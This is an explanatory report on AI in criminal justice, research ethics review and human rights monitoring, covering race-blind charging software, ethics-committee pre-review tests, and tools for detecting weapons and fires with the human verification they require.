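The most widely used software, bc2, uses a language model to remove race, names and physical descriptions. It also removes addresses and other locations, though the law doesn't require this. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, who developed bc2, report in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) that prosecutors used it for blind reviews in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

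### Does the software hide race?

Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from around the United States. They used a stronger language model to check for anything bc2 had missed, and used people's judgements of 103 documents to correct for that model's errors. After redaction, 3.3% of narratives still contained something that California requires offices to hide.

An earlier version left some clue that it was meant to remove, including locations, in 30% of narratives, compared with 6.7% for the latest version. One reason was that it missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. A prosecutor who notices "W/F" can protect only the case on the screen, whereas changing the software's instructions protects every later case. (The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured it on the same reports they had used to find the errors.)

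Hiding the required words doesn't fully hide race. Walia and colleagues built a statistical model to predict whether the arrested person was non-white from clues that a language model had found in each report. They checked how often it rated a non-white person as more likely to be non-white than a white person from the same county (random guessing would score 50%).

| Information available | Correct rankings |
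|---|---|
| The full narrative | 82% |
| What remains after the redaction that California requires | 70% |
| What remains after bc2's redaction | 63% |
| Only basics such as the county and alleged offence | 53% |

The results suggest California should also require offices to hide locations. An experienced local prosecutor might be better or worse than the model at guessing race.

Prosecutors are the only people who check the redaction in each case, and they seem to differ in how many mistakes they report. Contra Costa County recorded missed redactions in 678 of 17,933 cases, about 30 times the rate in Santa Cruz, which used the same software and recorded 12 in 9,741. The counties' police may write different kinds of report, but Santa Cruz's prosecutors may also have looked less closely or not recorded what they found.

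Walia and colleagues put the overall reported rate of incomplete redaction at 0.7%. This appears to include Los Angeles's cases in the total, although Los Angeles supplied no figures on failures. Without those cases, the rate is about 1.6%.

Some reviews also failed for reasons unrelated to the software. Outside Los Angeles, prosecutors could not complete a blind review in about 8,000 cases. In nearly half of these, the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information.

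### Does it change who gets charged?

Race-blind charging has not yet been shown to change who gets charged. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (*Blind Justice*, 2021) tested an earlier version in a large district attorney's office and found that charging rates barely changed, overall or by race. But they had found little sign of bias there beforehand, so there may have been little to correct. Yolo County, which adopted the system in 2021, also found no statistically significant difference in charging by race, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025).

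The system could matter more in places with more bias. Walia and colleagues have finished a randomised trial, but their September 2026 paper doesn't give its results. They also say blinding could do harm in a county where most suspects come from a disadvantaged group, because prosecutors might assume that every suspect whose group is hidden belongs to it, and treat everyone more harshly.

The required explanation is a weak check on any single decision because the second review nearly always includes evidence missing from the first, and a prosecutor can usually cite some of it as the reason for a change. The records are more useful across many cases, where researchers could see whether an office reversed its blind decisions against charging more often for Black suspects than for white ones after seeing the full file. California requires counties to collect the data needed for this analysis.

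A larger limitation is that the blind stage covers only the decision whether to charge. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research finding that prosecutors' choice of charges, especially charges with mandatory minimum sentences, accounted for much of the racial gap in federal sentences. California prosecutors choose the charges after seeing the full file.

Some public defenders have a more basic objection. Brendon Woods, Alameda County's chief public defender, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods and prosecutors will eventually learn the person's race anyway. Some defenders think prosecutors should consider race as a reason for leniency, which blind review makes impossible.

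Prosecutors mostly complain about the time and money blind review takes. Offices using the software behind bc2 have reported, anecdotally, that it adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case. Santa Clara County put its costs for 2025–26 at $4.3 million, while the much smaller Sutter County expected to pay about $21,000. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates approved the counties' claim for reimbursement.

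### Searching for sentences and misconduct

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, argues that reforms often stall because they impose "information burdens" on overstretched staff. For example, to find people whose sentences deserve another look, staff may have to gather facts from thousands of long files.

In an invented example, a prosecutor's office has 10,000 old cases, and 300 of them deserve a review. A language model flags 500 files. Staff who read those files find 240 of the 300 cases, compared with about 15 if they had read 500 files at random. The tool misses the other 60 people, who are no worse off than they would be without the search unless the office starts to treat unflagged files as already reviewed. Prisoners therefore need to be able to apply for a review even if the tool has not flagged them.

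In *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality*, Weiss (2026) defends laws that let judges reduce sentences case by case, arguing that they can reduce disparities created by prosecutors and legislators even though judges vary. One of the cases is that of Kepa Maumau, who took part in three armed robberies at 20. Software could flag for review everyone with several robbery and firearms charges from that age, but it couldn't settle how much punishment is enough or how much weight to give a victim's fear of the person's release.

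Police misconduct files need even more care, because a mistaken flag can harm the officer. Suppose a search finds that an officer used the same sentence to justify 40 street stops. The officer may have invented the reason each time, or may have copied standard wording from a training manual. An investigator would need to compare the reports with body-camera footage before anyone disciplined the officer.

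### When a case needs individual approval

| Action | Who is harmed by an error? | Can someone correct it later? | What is left to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear an old misdemeanour | The person, if missed; possibly employers or neighbours, if wrongly cleared | Usually, if the state keeps a sealed copy | Almost nothing |
| Hide race in a police report | The suspect, if race shows; either side, if a relevant fact disappears | Partly, since the prosecutor later sees the full file | Little |
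| Flag a sentence for review | The prisoner, if missed | Yes, while the person is still in prison | Whether to shorten the sentence |
| Flag an officer for misconduct | The officer, if falsely accused; the public, if missed | Only partly, once an accusation spreads | What happened and whether it was wrong |
| Jail a defendant because of a risk score | The defendant, if harmless | No, the lost days are gone | Whether the risk justifies jail |

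Automation is easiest to defend when a mistake leaves people no worse off than before. If an automatic record-clearance program misses someone, they keep the record they already had. MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud, also acted without human approval, but its mistakes took money from people who had done nothing wrong.

However, whether an error benefits someone depends on whose interests count. A person whose record the state wrongly clears is better off, but an employer who needed to know about the conviction may not be. So it also matters whether the rule requires judgment. If the law clears a shoplifting conviction after seven clean years, a judge would only be checking the same facts as the program.

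Victims or prosecutors who want individual review are therefore often asking for a different law, one that would let a judge refuse to clear a record because of the harm done or doubts about whether the person has changed. That is reasonable, but requiring a judge to approve each case under the existing rule wouldn't give the judge that power.

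## How much of a research ethics committee's work can AI do?

AI can probably do much of the checking before a research ethics committee's decision, such as spotting a missing document or a consent form that contradicts the study plan. In the United States it can't make the decision itself, because federal rules leave that to the committee's members. The published tests are small and don't yet show that AI catches problems a committee would have missed.

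### From application to monitoring

A researcher who wants to study people sends the committee a protocol (a detailed plan of the study) and the consent form. Staff check whether the application is complete and whether the project needs review, which can be a close call. For example, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) surveyed doctors about invented patients and compared their priorities with those of 12 language models. Harvard Medical School's review board decided that this didn't count as research on human subjects.

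An American institutional review board then sorts studies by risk. Some low-risk research, such as an anonymous survey of adults, is exempt from most of the rules. Other minimal-risk research can get an expedited review by one or more members. Everything else goes to a meeting of the board.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lists what a review board must establish before it approves a study. The design must keep risks low, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge the study may produce. Researchers must also select participants fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it.

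The board's work continues after approval. Researchers must report unexpected harm and can't change the study without the board's agreement unless a participant is in immediate danger. The board reviews higher-risk studies at least once a year and may send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent.

### Where the US rules require people

This regulation, known as the Common Rule, covers most research that federal agencies fund. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main interests are not scientific, and someone with no ties to the institution. More than half of the members, including a non-scientist, must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present must approve the study. On a board of five, three members can therefore hold a meeting and two can approve a study.

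The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has very similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Its quorum requirements are the same, according to UC San Diego's *Quorum* (2025). Its membership rule, which comes after eCFR's *§ 56.106 Registration* in the federal code, also forbids a board whose members all come from one profession.

The chair or experienced members chosen by the chair carry out expedited reviews. They can approve a study or require changes, but only a full meeting can reject it. Sabai's *IRB Expedited Review* (2026) shows that both agencies impose this limit. It protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer, but participants have less protection from a careless one. However, expedited review covers only minimal-risk studies and minor changes to approved research, and the board must keep its other members informed of what it approves this way.

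Many studies never reach a committee meeting. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) counts 122 new submissions in one period at its medical campus. Of these, 81 were exempt, 32 had an expedited review and nine went to the full board. If an AI summary leaves out a risk, several people at a meeting might still notice it, but an expedited review may have only one person who could.

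### The UK's national service

The UK runs its health research committees as a national service. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), members are volunteers from a range of backgrounds and professions, and a project that needs review can't start until a committee gives a favourable opinion. Committees have 30 days to review a drug trial after receiving a valid application.

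In general, any committee in the UK's research ethics service can review any study, whereas many American institutions run their own boards. A shared AI tool would therefore be easier to introduce in the UK, but a fault in it could affect research across the country. The service issued final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026).

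UK committees accept what researchers tell them without investigating whether it is true. An AI system that reads only the application couldn't verify it either. One that also searches medical journals could look for evidence that the application left out, which would add a check to the committee's review rather than only speeding it up.

### Which tasks the rules leave open

The Common Rule doesn't mention AI. It leaves most of the preparation to each board and reserves the decisions for members.

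| Task | Do the US rules require a person? | Can a member easily check the AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Find missing documents | No | Yes |
| Compare the consent form with the protocol | No, but the board must ensure that participants get the required information | Yes for a mismatch the AI reports, no for one it misses |
| Suggest exempt, expedited or full review | An expedited reviewer must judge whether the risk is minimal; the rules don't say who decides that a study is exempt | Usually, by reading the official categories |
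| Draft questions for the researcher | No, but the board decides which changes to require | Yes |
| Search for earlier evidence of harm | No | Only in part |
| Weigh risks against benefits | Yes | No, because there is no answer key |
| Approve or reject a study | Yes | No, for the same reason |

If a protocol calls for four blood samples and the consent form mentions three, AI can point to both passages, and a committee member can confirm the mismatch in a minute. But if the question is whether healthy volunteers should undergo a painful procedure for a modest discovery, the member has to work through the question again to check the AI's answer.

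The Common Rule's provision for outside experts is the closest it comes to describing an AI adviser. A board can invite experts to help with a study, but they may not vote. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* that regulators should say explicitly that AI can't vote or count towards a quorum, though they know of no board that has let it do so. An explicit ban would easily settle the point, but it wouldn't stop a member from pasting an AI's risk assessment into a review and voting accordingly. As with Virginia's law on court decisions, members can comply by taking part, however little thought they give the case.

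In 2015 US regulators proposed letting researchers rely on an online questionnaire to determine whether their lowest-risk studies were exempt. The regulators left this out of the final rule. The questionnaire wouldn't have needed AI, because it would have applied fixed categories, much like the programs that clear old convictions.

### Little guidance for reviewers

Regulators have published more about AI in the research that committees review than about committees' own use of AI. In its plan for 2026–28, the Health Research Authority promises to help members review studies of AI and to clarify what is expected of researchers who use AI to write protocols or explain studies to participants. The plan contains no rules for members who want to use AI in their own reviews. In the United States, SACHRP's *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise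 concerns research that involves AI. SACHRP is an advisory committee, and its recommendations are not official policy.

The closest official discussion is about animal research. *Generative AI in animals in science*, which the UK government's advisory Animals in Science Committee sent to a minister in February 2026, covers the opportunities and risks of AI in licensing and ethical oversight.

Some hospitals have rules on applicants' use of AI. William Osler Health System's *Use of Generative AI in Submissions to Osler REB* explains how to disclose AI use and forbids putting confidential information about participants into generative AI systems. A reviewer who uploads a protocol to such a system could also expose confidential information. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an application may name a tribal community or workplace that the researchers will leave out of the published paper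 to protect the people in it.

The board at Emplify Health-Gundersen now asks applicants whether AI helped write the protocol, according to *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*. Harter, interviewed there, describes researchers who assume the board will catch ethical errors, while the board assumes the researchers knew what they were doing. If software writes the section on risks and another program summarises it for the board, perhaps nobody on either side has thought hard about the risks.

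### What the tests measured

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the main facts from Japanese research documents. They ran each task ten times. GPT-4o described the study's aims and background with full accuracy in eight runs, and GPT-4 did so in three. The other runs were partly accurate. Both models got the design, risks and benefits right every time.

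GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on the prompt. With a customised prompt, it listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs. With a standard prompt, it listed between three and eight, and the longer lists included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, which are safeguards rather than benefits. A committee member who relied on such a list could overestimate the benefits to participants and be too willing to accept the risks.

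In one error, "trastuzumab BS" became "trastuzumab". In Japanese drug names, "BS" marks a close copy of an existing biological drug, so omitting it could make a committee think of a different product.

One assessor marked the outputs, and the researchers didn't compare them with a committee's review. The ten runs also appear to have used the same documents, so they show that the answers were fairly stable, but not how the models would perform on an unusual study.

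*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tests AI on work closer to that of a committee's office. The researchers used 32 standard questions to check participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications against UK standards, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance than ChatGPT-4o or Microsoft Copilot. Current models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024. But six applications are too few to show how often any model misses a rare and serious problem.

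Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave three chatbots ten invented cases of the kind that ethics boards handle. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* reports that the chatbots were effective at identifying violations of good practice, conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants. However, Hosseini and colleagues say that the study didn't evaluate the quality of the chatbots' assessments. They add that none of the chatbots dealt consistently with quorum requirements, and that the chatbots' risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent.

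Hosseini and colleagues describe a University of Pittsburgh test in which AI systems checked animal research proposals for common errors before human experts reviewed them. The systems' average precision was at least 80%, so on average up to one flag in five was a false alarm. That is tolerable if staff can dismiss false alarms quickly. But precision doesn't measure how many errors a system misses, so a tool that correctly flagged ten errors and missed ninety would still have a precision of 100%.

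Some AI applications meant to help researchers prepare ethics submissions are weak. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 of them, in which only five could describe an ethics board's role, the research it reviews and the standard requirements for consent.

A better test would plant known problems in realistic protocols and compare how many are found by committee members alone, AI alone and members with AI. Suppose members and AI each find 70 of 100 planted problems. If they miss the same 30, the AI adds nothing. If their misses are unrelated, together they could find about 91. Measuring only the AI's accuracy wouldn't show which is the case.

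### How much committees disagree

A test also needs a standard to judge the AI against, and human committees don't provide a consistent one. In a 2006 study, Lee Green and colleagues followed one observational study through review at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites expedited it. Another 31 required a full review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky.

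These figures imply that two sites picked at random would have handled the study the same way only about 56% of the time. A program that always answered "full review" would have matched 72% of the sites, even though the study was supposed to qualify for the quicker route. High agreement with committees can therefore reflect a shared habit of caution rather than good judgement.

Committees also disagree about what is wrong with a study. In 1982 Goldman and Katz reported that university boards applied ethical and consent standards inconsistently when they reviewed the same deliberately flawed protocols. Fukataki and colleagues describe Japanese review boards whose comments range from a structured assessment to "no issues". *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* adds that boards have to work out for themselves how to handle new technologies. AI trained on past decisions would probably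 help least with studies that involve such technologies.

Some of this variation is reasonable. A trial may be safe at a large hospital with an intensive care unit and unsafe at a small clinic, and a local committee member may know that a community has reason to distrust researchers. But local conditions can hardly explain why near-identical clinics in one health system gave the same observational study four different answers.

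Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most studies that run at more than one American site to use a single review board. That spares researchers the contradictory demands, but it doesn't show which board would have been right. It also makes that board's decision more important, along with any AI advice it relies on.

### Would AI make review faster?

Supporters of AI review point to the cost and backlog of human review. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports their argument that language models could flag errors and omissions, leaving committee members more time for difficult ethical questions. Hosseini and colleagues mostly argue against delegating review to AI, but they cite figures that support the complaint about cost. In a 2023 report, boards at accredited academic institutions had budgets from about $295,000 to $2.5 million.

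How much time AI could save depends on what causes the delay. At Boston University, a typical full-board review took 22 days, and the researcher had the application for only about one of those days. AI could help staff prepare a file sooner, but if the board meets once a month, the file still has to wait for the next meeting. People can also work quickly when a study is urgent. A UK committee reviewed an application for an Ebola vaccine trial in five days in 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *HRA Latest*.

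The Veterans Affairs study suggests that AI would be better used to help researchers fix wording before they apply. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required any change of substance. Most of the rest asked for different wording in the consent form. *EthicAlly* (2025), a prototype for the social sciences and humanities, similarly flags issues that a committee would probably raise. Its developer does not claim that AI could replace the committee's review.

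The same technology could make matters worse if committees use it to write their questions. Members are less likely to raise trivial queries when they have to write each one themselves. A program can produce thirty in seconds, and the researcher has to answer them all. Some may also fall outside the committee's job. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-term effects of a study's findings on public policy as a research risk, but an AI asked for "ethical concerns" could easily list them.

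### Consistency and authority

The most ambitious proposal is to adapt language models to research ethics review and give them access to a board's policies and past decisions. Spirit of Science Policy's *Chat-IRB?* describes uses that range from screening applications to asking a board to justify a decision that departs from its precedents.

Asking for a reason is a modest, useful step, because a board may not remember how it treated a similar study three years ago. But consistency can preserve old mistakes. If a board has always sent simple surveys to a full meeting, the first member who suggests an expedited review will be asked to explain why. That member may find it easier to follow precedent than to write an explanation. Child abuse screeners in Allegheny County likewise had to do more work to disagree with their tool.

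Hosseini and colleagues argue that people must always make the final decision because ethical review involves value judgements. They add that today's AI can't make such judgements with human empathy or an understanding of cultural context. That part of the argument could weaken as models improve. The stronger objection to giving AI this authority is that it would not be answerable for its decisions, even if it predicted every decision of an excellent committee. A participant who is injured can ask why the members thought the risk was acceptable, and an institution can replace members who have no good answer. Committees also include a member from outside the institution, partly because researchers and their employer have an interest in getting the study approved.

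This objection is strongest for the risky studies that a committee actually discusses, because exempt research seldom gets any deliberation that AI could displace. It also assumes that members do the ethical reasoning themselves. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that institutions often rely on checklists, and a member who ticks boxes without understanding them offers participants little more than a program would. Hosseini and colleagues fear that AI would make this worse by letting both researchers and reviewers avoid ethical reasoning. That is plausible, though nobody has measured it in ethics committees.

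Errors in ethics review are also harder to discover than errors in published research, because outsiders rarely see the applications. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI could miss or play down a risk, and cite the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a study at Johns Hopkins University. Investigators blamed her death partly on an inadequate review of earlier evidence about the drug, and faulted both the researcher and the board. But people missed the drug's risk without AI, and an additional search by a good AI system might have found it. The case is a reason to use AI as an additional check on the literature, but not as the only one.

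Hosseini and colleagues suggest using AI after members have finished their review, to look for issues they overlooked or inconsistencies with other decisions. Like reading a case file before its AI summary, this saves no time. A committee could instead have staff use AI at the start to find missing documents and contradictions, and have members record their own view of the risks before seeing the AI's assessment.

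Money affects both sides of this dispute. Critics quoted by Zhao worry that commercial review boards would put efficiency first. Hosseini's co-authors include staff of Advarra, a commercial review company, and of the organisation that accredits American research protection programmes. Both organisations have a stake in how much of this work people continue to do, although Advarra could also profit from automating reviews.

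### Algorithms for hospital ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees deal with patient care rather than research. A doctor or family might ask one whether to continue life support for a patient who can't speak. The committee usually advises, and the patient, family or doctor decides, so AI used here would be giving advice to the committee.

METHAD, which Meier and colleagues presented in 2022, is one such algorithm. A user enters facts about the case, such as whether the patient can make decisions, what the patient wants, and how treatment is likely to affect the length and quality of life. Weighted links connect these facts to three principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program recalculates the values until they settle, then gives a number for how strongly it recommends the treatment. The researchers set the weights by training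 the program on cases that ethicists had already judged. They presented it as a proof of concept and did not propose it for use on wards.

METHAD's weights make its trade-offs easier to inspect than a language model's, but they don't make those trade-offs correct. If a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, a program that gives autonomy a high weight will advise respecting the refusal, and one that gives more weight to benefit may advise treatment. The patient's outcome can't show which advice was ethically right, so the only available test is whether ethicists agree with it. METHAD also leaves out justice, so it can't help a hospital decide which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed.

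A general language model can discuss considerations that METHAD's designers didn't include, but it may also be persuasive when it is wrong. In a pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's and judged which was more useful. Such judgements measure how helpful the advice seems to readers, which matters to a committee, but not whether it is sound. Before asking a model for advice, a hospital could give it pairs of options like those in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* and see which considerations it tends to favour. If the model usually put longer life ahead of comfort, for example, the committee could allow for that when a patient has asked for the opposite.

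## What must people verify when AI is used to monitor human rights?

People must verify that each piece of evidence is genuine, that it comes from the right place and time, and that it supports the accusation an organisation wants to publish. Human rights groups have mainly used AI before this step, to find evidence among millions of files. Investigators usually have to answer factual questions, such as whether a rocket hit a particular school, rather than weigh risks against benefits as a research ethics committee does. It is harder for them to account for evidence that the AI leaves out.

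### From a phone video to a published finding

Investigators work with videos, satellite images, testimony and documents. Online footage can vanish quickly, because platforms remove violent material and people delete their own posts. The most graphic videos are often the best evidence and the most likely to disappear, so investigators may have to save a video before they know whether it is genuine.

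Few laws require a person to check AI's work in human rights monitoring, and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules generally don't apply to it. The requirement comes mostly from professional standards and rules of evidence, since a court will want to know where a video came from and who has handled it.

The main standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center. "Open source" here means material that any member of the public can lawfully obtain. The Protocol is guidance rather than law. It divides an investigation into six phases, which investigators often repeat.

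| Phase | What investigators should do |
|---|---|
| Online inquiry | Search in all relevant languages with several search engines; record the search terms and the name and version of any automated monitoring tool |
| Preliminary assessment | Decide whether an item looks relevant and reliable, and whether it is likely to disappear |
| Collection | Save at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page |
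| Preservation | Keep an untouched original, work on a copy and log everyone who handles it |
| Verification | Examine the source, the file and the content, and see whether they fit together |
| Investigative analysis | Draw conclusions, document any processing and watch for bias in algorithms |

Investigators should also compute a hash for each saved file, which is a string of characters derived from the file's contents. If a hash computed years later matches the original, nobody has changed the file since the investigator saved it. A hash can't show that the video was genuine when it was saved, so verification is a separate phase.

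Suppose a video appears to show an unexploded bomb in a street. An investigator reads the account's other posts to see whether its owner was in the country where the video was supposedly filmed. She checks the file for signs of editing, although social media platforms often remove the embedded data on when and where it was recorded. She then matches the buildings and hills to satellite images (geolocation), estimates the time of day from the shadows (chronolocation), and looks for other footage of the same attack. Software that only recognises the bomb does not establish where or when the video was filmed, or whether it is authentic.

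Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators must understand any automated process they use, and they or its developers must be able to explain it in court. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network picked out a particular frame. This gap matters little if a person then verifies the video, because the video is the evidence and the software only found it. But the defence can still ask what the software did not find, including footage that would help the accused.

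### Looking for one weapon in three million videos

Harvey and LeBrun (2023), in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, describe software that detects the 9N235, a small bomb that rockets scatter over a wide area. It is common in Ukraine and often fails to explode. Harvey's project, VFRAME, had only a few hundred photographs of it from the internet, many of them duplicates, so the team made its own:

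1. They took about 200 photographs of a real 9N235 without its explosive and built an accurate 3D model from them.
2. They used the model to generate over 10,000 artificial images, varying the light, dirt, damage and camera lens.
3. They 3D-printed replicas and photographed them outdoors, so that the software would also learn from real scenes.
4. They tested the software on 2,099 examples of the bomb, mostly in their own photographs and video.

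The software found 2,076 examples of the bombs (98.9%) and missed 23. It also raised 63 false alarms, so 97% of its detections were right.

These figures probably overstate how well the software would do in an investigation. Only 44 of the 2,099 examples came from social media, and 1,328 came from sets of images made wholly or partly with replicas. Harvey and LeBrun have not released the test images, partly because field images could reveal sensitive locations, and they warn that undisclosed tests make it easy for developers to exaggerate. Bombs were also common in the test. In an archive where one video in a thousand shows the weapon, false alarms would make up a much larger share of what the software flags.

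VFRAME has also searched the Syrian Archive, a collection of online footage from the war in Syria. In 2020 the archive held more than 3.3 million items, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and people verified the times and places by hand. Ars Electronica's *who owns the truth* reports that a 2022 pilot detected another cluster munition, the RBK-250, in over 1,000 of the archive's videos. AI made this search possible, since no team could have watched every video to look for one weapon. But the number of detections doesn't show how many videos of the weapon the AI missed.

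In a separate experiment, researchers built a similar tool to look for UK-made cluster munitions in footage of airstrikes. Experts still had to verify the videos it flagged, and Nesta reported that the tool's precision was unclear because testing was unfinished.

A correct detection doesn't prove a crime. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but both must obey the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An investigator who has confirmed that the object is a 9N235 submunition still needs to establish who fired it, what they were aiming at and who was nearby.

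### The 200 videos that nobody watches

In an invented example, an archive holds one million videos, and 1,000 of them show a particular weapon. The software finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It returns 10,790 videos, of which 800 show the weapon and 9,990 are false alarms. Reviewers who watch the flagged videos can remove the false alarms, but they never see the 200 that the software missed.

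Those videos are among 989,210 unflagged ones, so reviewers choosing at random would have to watch about 4,950 to expect to find one. Even then, they would have a 37% chance of finding none.

A better way to find more of the relevant videos is to lower the software's threshold for flagging them. Suppose that at a low threshold the software finds 95% of the relevant videos but also flags 5% of the irrelevant ones, and each video takes two minutes to check.

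| Method | Videos to watch | Right videos found | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 10,790 | 800 | 360 hours |
| Lenient setting | 50,900 | 950 | 1,697 hours |
| No AI | 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000 | 33,333 hours |

Each of the 150 extra videos takes about nine hours to find, compared with about 165 hours by random sampling. The strict setting takes one person about nine weeks, the lenient one about ten months, and watching everything about 16 years. Harvey and LeBrun suggest that a large project start with the software's highest-confidence detections and move on to lower-confidence ones when time permits.

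Investigators can also search the unflagged videos more effectively than by picking them at random. Once they have confirmed an attack on a town, they can watch all the other videos filmed there that day.

The number of attacks the software misses matters more than the number of videos it misses. If it misses 20% of videos, an attack filmed by one person has a 20% chance of being missed. If three people film the attack and the software's misses are unrelated, the chance falls below 1%. The real difference would be smaller, because the videos may share the same poor light or show the same damaged bomb. The software is therefore most likely to miss attacks in places where few people have phones, and these places already receive less attention.

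### Burned villages seen from space

Records of wartime destruction long depended on eyewitnesses and on people searching images by hand. In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, Mueller, Hersh and Groeger (2020) called such data scarce, incomplete and potentially biased. They trained a model to measure damage to buildings in Syrian cities.

*Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes a newer system that looks for burned areas in Sudan, where investigators often can't reach the places under attack. The system divides satellite images, in which each pixel covers three metres, into tiles about 96 metres across. A neural network summarises each tile as a list of 128 numbers before an attack and another list after it, and the system flags the tile if the two lists differ enough. It needs no labelled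 examples of burned villages because it learned what ground looks like from images of floods and other disasters.

In good conditions, the system could deliver results 24 to 30 hours after the satellite took the picture. Most of that time is spent waiting for the image, and clouds could make the wait much longer.

| Place | Share of burned tiles found | Share of flagged tiles that were right |
|---|---|---|
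| Sarafaya (village) | 83% | 80% |
| Muqrin (village) | 82% | 79% |
| Gandahar Market | 75% | 68% |
| El Fasher (city) | 66% | 62% |
| Jaranga (village) | 64% | 60% |

False alarms came mainly from older burn marks and debris that looked charred. The fires the system missed were mostly small and scattered, some of them smaller than a pixel. Human analysts would also struggle to see those in the same image, so they need a sharper image or a witness.

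At least three analysts reviewed each scene to measure these results, and they agreed more than 90% of the time. They knew where to look because other reports had already documented the five attacks. The study therefore shows how well the system outlines a known fire, but not how often it would raise false alarms elsewhere in Sudan.

The system could produce many false flags when it searches a large area. The El Fasher scene contains about 590 tiles. If 50 of them had burned, the system would flag about 53 tiles, 33 of them correctly, and an analyst could easily check all 590. At the same error rate, 1,000 square kilometres with no fires would produce about 4,000 false flags. Open country might produce fewer than a damaged city, but somebody would need to test that before relying on the system to find unreported attacks.

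Even a perfect map of burned tiles wouldn't show who started the fires, and Atwal and colleagues don't examine the cause. The project that supplied the analysts combined images with interviews, social media posts and reports from other organisations to confirm that an attack took place.

### Sorting what the UN recommends

A mistake matters less when AI only sorts documents that are already public. In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine one another's human rights records. They review 42 countries a year and make as many as 8,000 recommendations. UPR Info, a small organisation, sorts these by topic so that campaigners can find, for example, every recommendation a government has received on torture.

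HURIDOCS's *By using machine learning, human rights organisations can better curate large information* (2021) describes a model that suggests topics for each new recommendation in UPR Info's database. HURIDOCS, which builds software for human rights groups, trained the model, a language model called BERT, on more than 60,000 recommendations that people had already labelled. UPR Info's staff accept or reject each suggestion. Updating the database after new reviews used to take two to three months and now takes one week. Staff also decide when to publish an entry, according to HURIDOCS's *UPR Info is making human rights recommendations more accessible*.

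Staff who check the model's suggested topics can notice omissions as well as errors, because a recommendation is usually only a sentence or two long. The UN holds three review sessions a year, each producing up to about 2,700 recommendations. One person working through one session's recommendations in a 40-hour week would have just under a minute for each, which is enough to read them but leaves little time for doubtful cases. Careful checking matters because the staff's decisions also train the model. If they approve a wrong topic, the model becomes more likely to suggest it again.

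The UN human rights office uses similar technology in its Universal Human Rights Index, which combines these recommendations with those of UN committees and experts. Geneva Academy's *Universal Human Rights Index* says machine learning classifies entries by theme, affected group and development goal. UN Human Rights Analytics' *Every recommendation the UN has ever made on human rights* (2026) counts 267,537 country-specific observations in the index. If the software files one under the wrong theme, a campaigner may miss it, but the text stays public and nobody faces a false accusation.

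### Evidence at the International Criminal Court

At the International Criminal Court (ICC), AI handles evidence that could send someone to prison. Since 2023, anyone has been able to send potential evidence to the prosecutor through a website called OTPLink. The ICC says that AI and machine learning let the prosecutor's office handle more material and greatly reduce review time. *‘Making the office a global technological leader’* (Dalar Baysal, 2025) describes OTPLink as part of a wider overhaul called Project Harmony, which also includes the eVault and eDiscovery systems. A paper from the ICCBA, the association of lawyers who appear before the court, identifies further uses for AI in organising phone records, intercepted calls and satellite images.

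The court's prosecutor must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. A tool that ranks submissions by how closely they resemble known crimes could push exonerating material to the bottom of the list. Reviewers who read only the top of the list would miss it, even when working in good faith. Somebody therefore needs to run separate searches for evidence that contradicts the prosecution's case.

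In 2026 lawyers for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, asked the International Criminal Court (ICC) to require an expert report with every piece of digital evidence. The acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, called this "unreasonable, unnecessary and against the interests of judicial efficiency" in a September filing (Millenas, 2026, *ICC prosecution opposes Duterte defense bid to require expert reports*).

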